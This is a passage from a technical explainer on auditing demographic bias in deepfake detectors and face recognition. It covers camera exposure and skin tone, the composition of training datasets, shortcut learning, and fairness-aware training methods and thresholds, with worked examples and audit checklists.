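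A dark face is also stored with less contrast. If a shadow halves the light on one cheek, that cheek darkens by about 54 levels on a light face stored at a value of 200 out of 255, but by only about 24 on a dark face stored at 80. The shading that shows the dark face's shape therefore spans fewer levels, and compression more easily discards small differences.

Exposure can make either problem better or worse. A simple automatic camera aims for a medium average brightness across the scene, so a dark face in front of a white wall comes out too dark, and a pale face in front of a dark curtain comes out too bright. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) add in *Gender Shades* that default camera settings are calibrated for lighter skin. Calibration charts may not reveal the problem. On two charts Sirotin (2022) examined, the darkest colour sample had a lightness of 36, well above that of the darkest skin.

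Photographing everyone under the same lighting does not separate the effect of skin tone from that of the photograph. Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, measured the brightness of facial skin in 127,319 police-style portraits, taken with consistent indoor lighting against a grey background. Brightness averaged 138.7 out of 255 for African-American men and 188.3 for white men. They also measured how much brightness varied across each face, as an indication of detail. Among African-American men, this variation fell from 35.0 in pictures of medium brightness to 24.5 in the darkest ones. Among white men, it fell from 34.7 to 25.3 in the brightest ones, so overexposure reduced detail in light skin about as much as underexposure did in dark skin. The brightness range with the most detail contained 62% of white men's pictures but only 24% of African-American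 men's.

Lost detail could make a deepfake detector classify a real dark face as generated because noise reduction has smoothed it, or miss a generator's traces in a dark fake. In the AI-Face results, most detectors missed more fakes of dark-skinned people but wrongly flagged fewer real pictures of them, which fits the second possibility better. This evidence is weak because software assigned the skin-tone labels from the same pixels.

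### How face-recognition audits handled the photograph

In an earlier audit of face-analysis software, Buolamwini and Gebru tried to keep the photographs alike by collecting official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, with steady lighting and little variation in pose. They tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender on these portraits. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

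In Buolamwini and Gebru's dataset, about 97% of the darker-skinned people sat in African parliaments and 87% of the lighter-skinned people in European ones, so differences between countries' official photographs could be mistaken for an effect of skin tone. South Africa's 437 portraits allow a fairer comparison because about a fifth of them show lighter-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru found the same trend in these portraits as in the full dataset, with the highest error rates for darker-skinned women.

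In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 face recognition algorithms on 18.27 million government photographs of 8.49 million people. These algorithms decide whether two pictures show the same person. A false match mistakes two people for one, and a missed match fails to recognise the same person. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, even in good photographs. Missed match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3, and which groups had higher rates depended on the pictures. Black people had the lowest rate of missed matches in police portraits, but in poorer pictures from border crossings, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. The report shows that picture quality matters, but not how much of any gap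 it explains, because Grother and colleagues did not analyse causes or relate the errors to skin tone.

A test by the US Department of Homeland Security came closer to isolating the camera's effect. Cook, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition*, had 363 people use 11 commercial systems that take face pictures, and used one leading algorithm to match all the pictures. People with darker skin took longer to get through the systems and received lower scores when the algorithm compared two pictures of them. Measured skin reflectance predicted the scores better than self-reported race did. The effect varied in size between systems and almost disappeared for the most accurate one. Because the matching algorithm was always the same, this variation must have come from the way the systems took the pictures.

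Sirotin and Vemury (2021), from the same research programme, extended this to 148 combinations of camera system and algorithm. For each combination, they used a statistical procedure to select the personal characteristics that helped to explain the scores. It kept skin lightness in 61% of the models and race in only 6%. Taller people also tended to get lower scores, probably because of the height of the camera. Skin tone can similarly affect scores because of how the camera exposes the image, rather than because of bias in the algorithm.

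Wu and colleagues made an adjustment like those in the worked example, comparing false matches only among pictures of medium brightness. One algorithm, ArcFace, still made 3.9 times as many on African-American men as on white men, while a commercial algorithm made 65% fewer on African-American men. Exposure therefore did not explain the gap, and its direction depended on the algorithm. Sorting pictures by the brightness of the face, as they did, can also hide an effect of skin tone.

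Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025), in *Lights, Camera, Matching*, instead selected pairs of pictures from each group that were similar in brightness or well lit. In the same collection, white women had got lower scores than African-American women when software compared two pictures of the same person. This gap shrank by up to 46.8% when both pictures of a woman were almost equally bright, and by up to 57.6% when only well-lit pairs of a certain type remained. A stricter method, which matched the whole spread of brightness across the faces, reduced it by only 27% to 33%. The largest reductions come from a few thousand pairs at most, out of more than 110,000, and between two fifths and three quarters of the gap remained with every method.

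### A recent test with unplanned confounding

The UK's National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) shows how easily differences between groups can be confused with differences in conditions. In the summer of 2022, 401 volunteers walked past police cameras on five days in London and Cardiff, and the laboratory later ran Corsight's software on the video. At a threshold that police have used, the software recognised 94% of the Black men and 86% of the white men, a difference that was not statistically significant. The rate also varied by day, from 84% to 93%, and that difference was significant. More Black volunteers came on the day with the highest rate than on any other, which explains part of their higher rate. Comparing groups within each day would have removed this effect, although with 45 to 136 volunteers a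 day the groups would have been small.

The software's false alerts, in which it mistakes a passer-by for someone on a watchlist, followed a different pattern. With a much looser threshold and an unrealistically long watchlist, 10.2% of passes by Black women and 0.2% of passes by white women triggered a false alert.

The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested a different algorithm on still pictures of the same volunteers. At one threshold, searches with pictures of Black women produced false matches 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.4% for Black men and 0.04% for white people. The reference pictures came from police custody, and the test pictures followed the same standards for everyone. Skin tone and exposure are unlikely to explain most of the 25-fold difference between Black women and Black men, unless the women's skin tone or lighting was very different from the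 men's.

### From comparing two faces to judging one

These results do not predict how large a deepfake detector's gap will be or which group it will affect. A false match happens when a network scores two people's faces as too similar. A detector classifies a single image, so NIST's hundredfold differences have no direct equivalent in detection. Wu and colleagues also found that the software scores two equally underexposed pictures of different people as more similar, but this effect also depends on comparing two images.

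Gender classification resembles detection more closely, because in both tasks the software receives one image and chooses between two labels. But gender is a characteristic of the person, and the features that reveal it may vary with ethnicity, whereas whether a picture is real depends on how someone made it.

The camera's effect on missed matches is more relevant to deepfake detection, because it comes from detail the picture never captured. So is Grother and colleagues' recommendation to report both errors at one fixed threshold for everyone. Face recognition and deepfake detection also share their first step, finding the face. Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, trace unequal performance in working systems to that step, and many deepfake detectors also use open-source face finders.

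The official test closest to deepfake detection comes from New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs. Its identity app includes a liveness check, which judges whether a real person is in front of the camera. The department's *Identity Check Bias Evaluation Test Report* gives a 0% rejection rate for genuine users, both Māori and non-Māori. The app's face matching made more false matches for Māori and Pasifika people, which the department attributed at least partly to image quality after reviewing the pictures. Reviewing the failures can suggest a cause, but to confirm it the department would also need to know how often equally poor pictures of other people caused false matches.

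### The pulse signal on dark skin

Detectors that look for a heartbeat have a more direct physical reason to fail on dark skin. Melanin lies above the blood vessels and absorbs light on its way in and again on its way out. Light that bounces off the surface without reaching any blood carries no pulse signal, and it makes up a larger share of what dark skin reflects.

Suppose that a patch of light skin sends 9,000 photons to a pixel in each frame, and that the heartbeat changes this by 0.5%, or 45 photons. The random noise is about 95 photons. If dark skin sends 1,000 photons, the same heartbeat changes the number by at most 5, while the noise is about 32. The signal is therefore about half the size of the noise on the light skin and a sixth on the dark skin. Software recovers the pulse by averaging many pixels, and it needs nine times as many on the dark skin to get an equally clear result.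 Stronger light would make the pulse clearer on both.

Nowara, McDuff and Veeraraghavan (2020) combined three datasets covering 73 people and found that heart rate measurements from video were significantly less accurate for the darkest skin type, although the drop was smaller for some methods. A detector that treated a missing pulse as a sign of forgery would therefore flag more real videos of people with the darkest skin.

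No published test appears to report a pulse-based deepfake detector's errors by skin tone. Seibold and colleagues recorded twelve people, too few to compare groups. The prediction also assumes that such detectors measure the pulse, but Harraq and Aldwairi's rebuilt versions seemed to rely on colour flicker and on the source of the video. A useful test would film people of all skin tones under several light levels and record their true pulse with a finger sensor. If false positives rose where the video pulse disagreed with the sensor, the weak signal would be the likely cause.

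### The same face under different lights

The most convincing way to separate light from skin is to photograph each person more than once. Suppose that an auditor films 500 light-skinned and 500 dark-skinned people, each in bright and in dim light, and counts those whom the detector flags in only one of the two:

| Group | Flagged only in dim light | Flagged only in bright light | Effect of dim light |
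|---|---|---|---|
| Light-skinned | 25 | 5 | 20 of 500, or 4 points |
| Dark-skinned | 50 | 10 | 40 of 500, or 8 points |

Dim light raises the false positive rate in both groups, and by 4 points more among the dark-skinned people. Face shape, hair and make-up cannot explain the rise in either group, because each person is compared with themselves.

Casual Conversations already allows something like this, since a smaller version has two videos of each person, one dark and one bright where possible. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* tested the five winners of the DeepFake Detection Challenge on videos from the full collection. By weighted precision, all five did better on dark videos than on bright ones, although they did worst on the darkest skin. Dim light is therefore an unlikely explanation for their trouble with dark skin. However, the share of fakes affects this comparison too, and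 the paper does not give results for each combination of skin type and lighting, which would settle the matter.

Repeated pictures cannot show whether skin tone causes a gap that remains in good light, because dark-skinned and light-skinned people may also differ in face shape and hairstyle. One remedy is to compare people of different skin tones within a single ethnic group. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes how Krishnapriya and colleagues did this for face recognition. Three people rated the skin tone of African-American men in police-style portraits, and the team checked whether darker skin was more common among the pairs of different men that the software was most likely to confuse. According to Wu and colleagues, the team found no clear evidence that it was. An auditor could similarly check, within one ethnic group, whether darker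 skin is more common among the real photographs that a detector flags as fake.

*Identifying Bias in AI Using Simulation* (2018) placed a computer-generated person in a virtual room and varied skin type, wrinkles, head position and expression independently. Face-detection services from Microsoft, Google, IBM and Face++ missed the face more often when its skin was darker and, to a lesser extent, when it was older. Nothing else changed, so differences in hairstyle or camera could not explain the errors. But the darker skin reflected less of the virtual light, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of skin tone from that of exposure unless the researchers also vary the lighting.

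Simulation has a more basic drawback for deepfake detectors. Every simulated face is synthetic, so the test can measure missed fakes but not false positives. Relighting a real photograph with software has a similar flaw, because the result is an edited picture. To study false positives, an auditor has to change the light or the camera's exposure before taking the picture. For example, the auditor could photograph dark-skinned people in ordinary light and again in light strong enough to give their faces the same brightness and noise level as light-skinned faces. If the gap in false positives closed, underexposure would be the main cause. If it remained, the auditor would have to look inside the detector.

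## Tracing a gap to the training data

If a gap remains when everyone's photographs are equally good, the detector probably learned it from its training images. The usual explanation is that too few of those images showed people from the affected group. Auditors can check whether this is true of public collections, but experiments so far only partly support the explanation.

### Who appears in the common collections

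| Collection | Contents | People shown |
|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 1,000 real videos, 4,000 fakes | 61.7% of real videos show white people; under 5% show African or Indian people |
| Celeb-DF | 590 real videos, 5,639 fakes | About 70% men |
| FFHQ | 70,000 real photographs | Nearly 70% white, 4.2% Black |
| AI-Face | 400,885 real images, 1,245,660 fakes | 0.97% in the three lightest Monk shades |

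The FaceForensics++ figures come from Trinh and Liu, who had three people sort the subjects into two genders and five racial groups, using five frames per subject. Pairs of labellers agreed 76% of the time, so the smaller shares are rough estimates. Because developers also train face generators on FFHQ, the fakes may inherit its imbalance.

The imbalance grows when gender and skin tone are combined. Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection*, count about 485,000 images of medium-toned women in AI-Face's training data and about 4,600 of light-skinned men, a ratio of more than 100 to 1. Software assigned these skin tones from pixel colours, so the true ratio may differ.

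Most older collections came without demographic labels. In 2024 a team led by Ying Xu published labels for five of them (FaceForensics++, Celeb-DF, DeeperForensics, Google's DeepFakeDetection and the DeepFake Detection Challenge), covering about 1.8 million images. Lin and colleagues had three people check random samples from two of the five. The gender labels were right for 89.6% of the Celeb-DF images but only 70.9% of the DeepFakeDetection images, an error rate that could hide a real gap in detector errors between men and women. Lin and colleagues' own labels were right for 91% to 92% of the same images.

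### Fakes that mix two groups

Trinh and Liu found another problem in the FaceForensics++ fakes, which counting people does not reveal. The dataset lists the two people combined in each fake, and in 428 of the 720 pairs they examined (59%), the two differed in race or gender. Of the 66 fakes with an Asian woman's face, 40 put it on a white woman's head and only 7% put it on another Asian woman's. White women's faces were put on other white women's heads in 154 of 255 cases. Such mixing is hard to avoid in an unbalanced collection. Asian women supplied 66 of the 720 faces, so a partner chosen at random would be another Asian woman only about one time in eleven.

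The extra fakes that Trinh and Liu used to train three of their detectors had the same problem. For each fake, software searched 5,000 images for the face whose landmarks were closest to the original's, then blended the two. The search ignored race and gender, and 65% of a million sampled blends combined faces that differed in one or both. Asian women's faces were blended onto white women's faces 35% of the time and onto other Asian women's faces 21% of the time.

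Trinh and Liu suggest that this could teach a detector to link Asian features with fakeness. The mechanism would work like this:

1. The network sees many fakes in which an Asian woman's eyes, nose and mouth sit inside a white woman's hairline and jaw.
2. No real training example contains this combination, so responding to it reduces the network's training error.
3. The network learns a crude version of the rule, which responds to the Asian features even when the rest of the head matches.
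4. It then gives real photographs of Asian women higher scores.

The third step is doubtful. A real Asian woman's face matches her own head, so a network that had learned to spot mismatches between face and head should not flag her. The cruder rule, treating Asian features themselves as a sign of a fake, would help in training only if those features were more common among the fakes than among the real examples. There is little sign of this in the counts. White people supply 59% of the faces in the FaceForensics++ fakes and appear in 62% of the real videos.

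The detectors' errors also fit the theory only partly. The plain Xception detector, trained on FaceForensics++ alone, flagged real Asian women about as often as white men, although hardly any of the Asian women's faces in that dataset had been swapped within their own group. The large gap appeared after training with the blended fakes, which makes them a plausible cause, but they also added millions of images and a new kind of forgery. Trinh and Liu write that they could not pinpoint the source of the bias.

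The 59% figure probably overstates the mixing, too. It covers four manipulation methods, and two, Face2Face and NeuralTextures, transfer only an expression and leave the original person's face in place. A direct test would be to remake the blended fakes with partners from the same group, change nothing else, and retrain the detectors.

### Balancing the groups

Nadimpalli and Rattani (2022) made an early attempt to fix the imbalance in *GBDF*. They assembled 10,000 videos from FaceForensics++, Celeb-DF and DeeperForensics, half of men and half of women, and left out swaps between genders. They trained five detectors on FaceForensics++ and again on the balanced set. The table gives the average difference in equal error rate between men and women, in percentage points.

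| Test videos | Gap after training on FaceForensics++ | Gap after training on GBDF | Detectors with a smaller gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2 of 5 |
| Celeb-DF | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2 of 5 |
| GBDF | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5 of 5 |
| DeepFake Detection Challenge | 1.7 | 1.3 | 4 of 5 |

The gap clearly shrank only on videos from the balanced set itself. Even there, balance may not be the reason, because the new training set also had no cross-gender swaps and included more manipulation methods. Like AUC, the equal error rate misses gaps that appear when everyone shares one threshold. Nadimpalli and Rattani also published false positive rates, but some of their figures must be wrong. A detector's accuracy has to lie between the share of fakes it catches and the share of real videos it passes, but they reported 97.5% accuracy for their best detector, with shares of 95.2% and 90.9%.

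A group's size in the training data is a poor predictor of its error rate. Women appear in 58% of the real videos in FaceForensics++, yet four of the five detectors trained on it had higher equal error rates for women. AI-Face has far more pictures of medium-toned women than of dark-skinned men, but 11 of its 12 detectors wrongly flagged real pictures of the women more often, by 5 to 11 percentage points.

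Ezeakunne and colleagues isolated the effect of balanced training data more cleanly. They trained an Xception detector on AI-Face images in their original proportions, then again sampling equally from six groups defined by gender and skin tone. The largest gap between the groups, measured by max equalized odds, fell from 17.2 to 14.3 points, while the overall false positive rate rose slightly, from 12.2% to 12.7%. The smaller gap may be due to chance, given how much gaps can vary between training runs of the same detector.

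Drawing equally from each group also adds no new faces. In the full training runs, the software drew 300,000 images per round, 50,000 from each group. It would therefore have shown each picture of a light-skinned man about 11 times and used only about a tenth of the pictures of medium-toned women.

Unbalanced data does not always produce a large gap, either. Lin and colleagues trained a small network on top of the image model CLIP, using the same AI-Face images as for their 12 other detectors. Its largest gap between the six groups was 2.0 points, compared with 6.1 to 21.4 for the others. It classified 99.3% of the test images correctly, which left little room for a gap. Those images came from the same sources as its training set, so it might do worse on images from other sources.

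### More images, and more real ones

Adding data in the same proportions had mixed effects on the gap between the six groups, as it did on the gap by age. When Lin and colleagues' training sample grew from 20% of the AI-Face images to all of them, the AUC rose for all 12 detectors, but the largest gap between groups shrank for only seven. It grew for the other five, including EfficientB4, where it rose from 10.6 to 17.6 points. The gaps also changed erratically as images were added. SRM's was 18.4 points with 20% of the images, 30.1 with 40%, 20.4 with 60%, 12.6 with 80% and 15.1 with all of them.

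Changing the ratio of real to fake images had a more consistent effect. Lin and colleagues kept the total number of images constant and trained the detectors at real-to-fake ratios of 1:10, 1:1 and 10:1. The table compares the 1:10 and 10:1 results for four detectors.

| Detector | False positive rate, 1 real to 10 fakes | False positive rate, 10 real to 1 fake | Gap by gender and skin tone, 1 to 10 | Gap by gender and skin tone, 10 to 1 | Gap by age, 1 to 10 | Gap by age, 10 to 1 |
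|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 26.7% | 3.4% | 16.0 | 11.8 | 36.4 | 8.6 |
| PG-FDD | 14.2% | 5.1% | 10.3 | 9.4 | 28.9 | 11.1 |
| SRM | 27.2% | 11.6% | 21.5 | 24.0 | 36.8 | 36.5 |
| UnivFD | 33.9% | 0.4% | 12.1 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 10.3 |

When detectors were trained on more real images, the gap by gender and skin tone narrowed for nine of the 12 and the gap by age narrowed for 11. Lin and colleagues suggest that detectors trained on fewer fakes overfit less to the flaws of particular fakes.

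A simpler explanation is that a detector trained mostly on real images calls more pictures real. Going from one real image per ten fakes to ten real images per fake divides the odds that a training image is fake by 100. This lowers the scores of all pictures, which has much the same effect as raising the threshold. A detector that flags only 3% of real faces has less room for a gap in false positives, but it also misses more fakes. When the training mix went from equal numbers to ten real images per fake, nine detectors flagged fewer real faces but became less accurate overall, so they must have caught fewer fakes.

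After training on mostly real images, UnivFD flagged only 0.4% of real faces, so its remaining gap of 16.2 points must lie almost entirely in the fakes it missed. Training this way would help people who upload genuine pictures but could harm the people depicted in the missed fakes. To find out whether the ratio of real to fake training images makes a detector fairer, an auditor would have to compare versions trained on different ratios, using thresholds that give the same overall false positive rate.

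### The share of fakes within each group

The proportion of fake images can also differ between groups, which a count of each group's images does not show. In AI-Face's published results for pictures of dark-skinned people, Xception correctly identified 98.4% of the fakes and 90.5% of the real pictures, and classified 96.0% correctly overall. About 70% of the pictures must therefore have been fakes. The other detectors' rates give the same result. The training images probably have a similar mix, since they come from the same sources.

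| Group | Share of images that are fake | Real faces that Xception flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Light-skinned women | 81% | 18.9% |
| Medium-toned women | 78% | 16.6% |
| Medium-toned men | 77% | 12.8% |
| Light-skinned men | 74% | 17.7% |
| Dark-skinned men | 71% | 8.4% |
| Dark-skinned women | 67% | 11.3% |

For men and women together, 78% of the images of light-skinned people are fake, which is odds of 3.6 to 1, compared with 2.3 to 1 for dark-skinned people. A network that can recognise skin tone reduces its training errors by taking these odds into account. If it would give an ambiguous dark face a 50% chance of being fake, it would give an equally ambiguous light face 61%. This could explain why most AI-Face detectors flagged fewer real dark faces as fake and missed more fakes of dark-skinned people.

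The share of fakes in the training data cannot explain every gap. Dark-skinned women have the lowest share, yet Xception flagged their real pictures as fake more often than those of dark-skinned men. EfficientB4 flagged dark faces most often, the opposite of what these shares would predict.

Age accounts for some of the rest. Ezeakunne and colleagues found that 44% of the training images of light-skinned women show people under 25, compared with 9.5% of the images of dark-skinned men, and most detectors flag children and youths more often than adults. If Xception's false positive rate depended only on age, these proportions would give a rate of about 15.5% for light-skinned women and 11.9% for dark-skinned men. This 3.6-point difference is roughly a third of the actual gap. The estimate is rough because the published age mix includes fakes, while only real pictures can produce false positives.

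### Looking for shortcuts inside the detector

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. Ezeakunne and colleagues argue that detectors use skin texture as a shortcut. They made heat maps of the pixels that most affected each detector's score. On real pictures, EfficientB4 and DAG-FDD responded to broad areas of facial skin, whatever the person's group. But a heat map shows which pixels mattered, not which of their properties did. A detector that correctly checked for the smoothing left by a generator would also respond to skin.

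They also tested whether the detectors' internal features carry information about skin tone. They trained a simple classifier to predict from the features of 4,713 pictures whether the person's skin was light, medium or dark. IIL, in the table, is their own detector, which they trained to avoid cues that work in only some groups.

| Detector | Skin tone guessed correctly | Largest gap across skin tones, in points |
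|---|---|---|
| EfficientB4 | 75.6% | 8.3 |
| DAG-FDD | 62.9% | 6.6 |
| IIL | 60.1% | 0.7 |
| PG-FDD | 41.9% | 6.5 |

All four detectors' features predict skin tone better than always guessing the most common tone, which would be right 33.9% of the time. However, detectors whose features carry more information about skin tone do not always have larger gaps. IIL has the smallest gap, although its features reveal skin tone much better than PG-FDD's do. A detector's features can contain information about skin tone that does not affect its verdict, so an auditor who finds such information has found a possible shortcut and still has to show that the detector uses it.

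*Fair and Interpretable Deepfake Detection in Videos* (Yoshii, Sonoda and Srinivasan, 2025) looks for shortcuts without demographic labels. An image generator makes 200 pictures for each of 40 facial attributes, such as pale skin or baldness, and a simple classifier learns how the detector represents each attribute. Software then sorts the training frames into clusters and measures how strongly each attribute pushes the verdict towards "real" or "fake" in each combination of clusters. A trace of manipulation should push the verdict the same way in every combination, so if pale skin points to "fake" in only some of them, it is probably a shortcut.

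Yoshii and colleagues tested the idea by retraining a detector on data that favoured small clusters, then on data that also favoured clusters with suspected shortcuts. The second version had smaller gaps on three of four test collections and a larger one on the fourth, and its AUC was lower on three. It is unclear how well the method identifies shortcuts, because they did not check the suspected ones against known ones. Two of their tables also report gaps for the same full method that differ by up to 5 points. The 40 attributes include pale skin and youth but not dark skin, so the method could miss shortcuts involving it, which matter most to an auditor.

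### The order of checks

An auditor who has the training data can begin with cheap counts and leave retraining until last:

1. Count each group's real and fake images separately, and calculate the share of fakes in each group. A group with an unusually high share is at risk of false positives, however many images it has.
2. Compare the groups' ages, source collections, generators and file formats. One generator, DCFace, made 529,000 of AI-Face's 1.25 million fakes, so a detector may learn its habits and the faces it tends to draw.
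3. For face swaps, tabulate the group of the person who supplied the face against the group of the person who supplied the head.
4. Retrain the detector several times without changing anything, to see how much the gap varies by chance.
5. Change one suspected cause, for example by making the share of fakes equal in every group, and retrain the same number of times. Compare the gaps at the same overall false positive rate.

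Only the last step can establish a cause, and it needs the developer's code and computing power as well as the data.

Without the training data, an auditor has to work from the detector's verdicts and scores:

1. Ask the developer which collections it used, and look up their published composition.
2. Compare both errors for the affected group. If the detector flags more of the group's real pictures but misses fewer of its fakes, it may have learned to associate the group with fakes. If both errors are higher, too few training examples or poorer photographs are likelier causes.
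3. Use one face-swap program to make fakes within groups and across groups. If the detector catches the cross-group swaps much more often, it may rely on mismatched faces and heads. They may also simply have more visible seams, so the auditor should compare pairs of similar quality.
4. Train an open detector of similar design on the collections the developer named. If it does worse on the same groups, the training data becomes a likelier cause. If it does not, the developer's private data or its choice of threshold may be responsible.

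## Reducing the gap, in the detector and in its use

An auditor who has found the likely cause of a gap can report it to the developer or to the organisation that uses the detector. The developer can change how the detector learns or correct its scores afterwards. The organisation, which often bought the detector from someone else, can only change what happens when the detector flags a picture.

A change can narrow the gap without helping anyone. Suppose a detector flags 2% of group A's real pictures as fake and 6% of group B's. Lowering B's rate to 2% closes the gap, but so does raising A's to 6%, which harms A and does nothing for B. Researchers call the second change levelling down. An auditor can spot it by comparing each group's error rates before and after the change, because the gap is zero in both cases.

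### Training on the hardest examples

During training, a network gets a loss for each image, a number that grows as its score moves away from the right answer. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, so a small group's errors barely affect it. DAG-FDD, one of two methods by Ju and colleagues, instead minimises the average over the worst-off fraction of images, α. For n images with losses ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, that average is the smallest value, over all choices of λ, of

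λ + (1 / αn) × Σ max(ℓᵢ − λ, 0).

Suppose ten images have losses of 2.0, 1.5, 1.0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Their ordinary average is 0.56. If α is 0.3, any λ between 0.3 and 1.0 minimizes the objective. With λ = 0.5, the objective is 0.5 + (1.5 + 1.0 + 0.5) / 3 = 1.5, the average of the three largest losses. The other seven images do not affect that training step.

Training a detector to reduce its average loss on the worst fraction α of images, those with the highest loss, protects groups that nobody has labelled. If a group makes up at least α of the images, its average loss cannot exceed the average for those worst images. But the smallest α that Ju and colleagues tried was 0.1, so the guarantee never covered a group with less than a tenth of the images, and African and Indian people fall below that share in FaceForensics++. An image can also be hard for reasons unrelated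 to the person's group, such as blur or a wrong label.

The other method, DAW-FDD, uses group labels and applies the same idea twice. Within each group, it averages the losses of the hardest images, so that the fakes, which outnumber the real pictures, do not dominate the loss. It then averages over the groups with the highest losses. If four groups have losses of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 and α is 0.5, the training loss is the average of the two highest, (0.9 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.75.

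Ju and colleagues trained each version of a detector five times on FaceForensics++. The largest gap in false positive rates between groups defined by race and gender averaged 24.0 points with ordinary training, 13.8 with DAG-FDD and 11.5 with DAW-FDD. The overall false positive rate fell from 19.3% to 13.4% with DAG-FDD and 12.2% with DAW-FDD, while the share of fakes caught hardly changed. The false positive rate also fell in each group, so neither method narrowed the gap by making some groups worse off. But DAG-FDD, which trains without demographic labels, had a standard deviation of 11.9 points in its gap, so a single run could turn out no better than ordinary training. Cutting the training data down to equal group sizes did worse than either method, widening the gap from 17.9 points to 28.9 in a single run.

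### Keeping the gain on unfamiliar fakes

Those results come from test videos made in the same way as the training videos. In *Preserving Fairness Generalization in Deepfake Detection*, Lin, He and colleagues (2024) tested detectors trained on FaceForensics++ on other collections. On Google's DeepFakeDetection videos, DAW-FDD had a max equalized odds of 29.4 points, slightly worse than the 28.5 of an ordinary Xception detector. On Celeb-DF and the DeepFake Detection Challenge videos, it was still better than Xception, by 5 and 2 points respectively.

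They argue that the network's features mix signs of forgery with signs of race and gender, and that a fairer loss on the final score leaves this mixture in place. Their own detector, PG-FDD, tries to separate the two:

1. It takes training images in pairs, one real and one fake, and passes each through three encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features. One encoder covers the background, one the signs of forgery and one the person's demographic traits.
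2. It splits the signs of forgery into those that many forgery methods share and those peculiar to one method.
3. To keep the features separate, it has to rebuild each picture from its own features, and again after swapping in the forgery features of the other picture in the pair.
4. It combines the shared forgery features with the demographic ones and judges the picture from both, using a two-level loss like DAW-FDD's.
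5. It looks for network settings where small changes barely raise the loss, because such settings tend to work better on new data.

Step 4 makes demographic information available for the verdict because forgers alter the face, which also carries the signs of race and gender, so a detector that discards those signs may lose evidence of forgery too. When the team removed the demographic features, the gaps on unfamiliar collections grew. Training PG-FDD requires images from several forgery methods, with labels for race, gender and forgery method, but the detector needs none of these labels in use.

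Lu and colleagues compared PG-FDD with other detectors, including their own, FairReL. FairReL freezes most of a large pretrained image model and trains only a thin layer of adjustments. It penalises any adjustment that shifts one group's real pictures, or one group's fakes, away from those of other groups. Like PG-FDD, it needs group labels only in training. All the detectors were trained on FaceForensics++, and Lu and colleagues set each threshold in advance to catch 90% of the fakes in that collection. Each cell gives the AUC (out of 100) and then max equalized odds in points.

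| Detector | Celeb-DF | DeepFakeDetection | DeepFake Detection Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception, ordinary training | 70.9 / 16.8 | 76.7 / 18.1 | 60.6 / 37.2 |
| GenD, designed for unfamiliar fakes | 80.9 / 11.1 | 86.4 / 17.8 | 66.9 / 41.4 |
| DAW-FDD | 70.5 / 11.2 | 73.7 / 13.4 | 58.4 / 35.9 |
| PG-FDD | 75.4 / 9.1 | 82.3 / 10.3 | 63.7 / 34.0 |
| FairReL | 80.6 / 7.0 | 86.1 / 9.0 | 66.3 / 30.0 |

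The fairness methods keep part of their advantage on unfamiliar collections. GenD had the highest AUC on the hardest collection but also the widest gap, so better detection does not close the gap by itself. On that collection, FairReL had a higher AUC than Effort, the detector it builds on, for all six groups, so its gain did not come from doing worse on any of them. The largest rise, 2.7 points, was for Black women, for whom Effort had performed worst. Even so, a 30-point gap in a detector with an AUC of 66 is far too large for any use that affects people.

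### False positives under 3.4% in six groups

The best results so far come from IIL, a detector Ezeakunne and colleagues trained to avoid cues that work in only some groups. Each training step first freezes the detector and sorts the six groups, defined by gender and skin tone, into sets on which the detector's losses differ as much as possible. It then updates the detector, penalising any cue whose best use differs between those sets. Two further penalties apply to differences in average score between groups, one over all pictures and one over real pictures only.

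The penalties have to be used together. When the team kept the score penalties but dropped the one on group-specific cues, the detector classified every picture as fake, just as the top entries in the NeurIPS fairness competition had done.

On the AI-Face test, IIL flagged less than 3.4% of real faces in each of the six groups and caught more than 97% of the fakes in each. In the group with the most false positives, PG-FDD flagged 16.9% of real faces and EfficientB4 flagged 33.0%. IIL's false positive rates were within 1.5 points of each other, and its gap between age groups was only 1.1 points, although it had no age labels in training. Judging by the published accuracy figures, IIL missed slightly more fakes overall than an ordinary Xception detector, about 1.0% compared with 0.7%.

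IIL needs gender and skin-tone labels for its training images, and its labels came from software. Nobody has shown that its gains carry over to unfamiliar fakes. Ezeakunne and colleagues report results on four collections, but AI-Face draws on all four, and they state that this is not a true test of transfer. IIL's largest gap was 5.6 points on DeepFakeDetection and 24.1 on FaceForensics++. On Celeb-DF, five of the ten other detectors had gaps of exactly 12.5, 37.5 or 87.5 points, all multiples of one eighth, so the comparison may rest on only eight real pictures for one group.

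### Separate thresholds for each group

A developer can give each group its own threshold without changing the finished detector's network. A common method is to test every threshold on labelled images and pick, for each group, the one with the largest difference between the true and false positive rates. Using these thresholds requires knowing the group of every face the detector classifies.

Ezeakunne and colleagues tested this step by itself and as part of FYC, their two-stage method. The first stage of FYC narrows the differences between groups on real pictures through 10 to 15 hours of further training on one graphics processor. The second stage sets separate thresholds. The table shows the largest gap between the six AI-Face groups, in points. The figures for further training alone are calculated from the published percentage reductions.

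| Detector | Original | Group thresholds alone | Further training, one threshold | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 10.5 | 9.6 | 2.7 | 6.5 |
| EfficientB4 | 17.6 | 9.9 | 11.5 | 8.8 |
| DAG-FDD | 12.2 | 7.5 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| PG-FDD | 9.6 | 9.9 | 5.6 | 5.8 |

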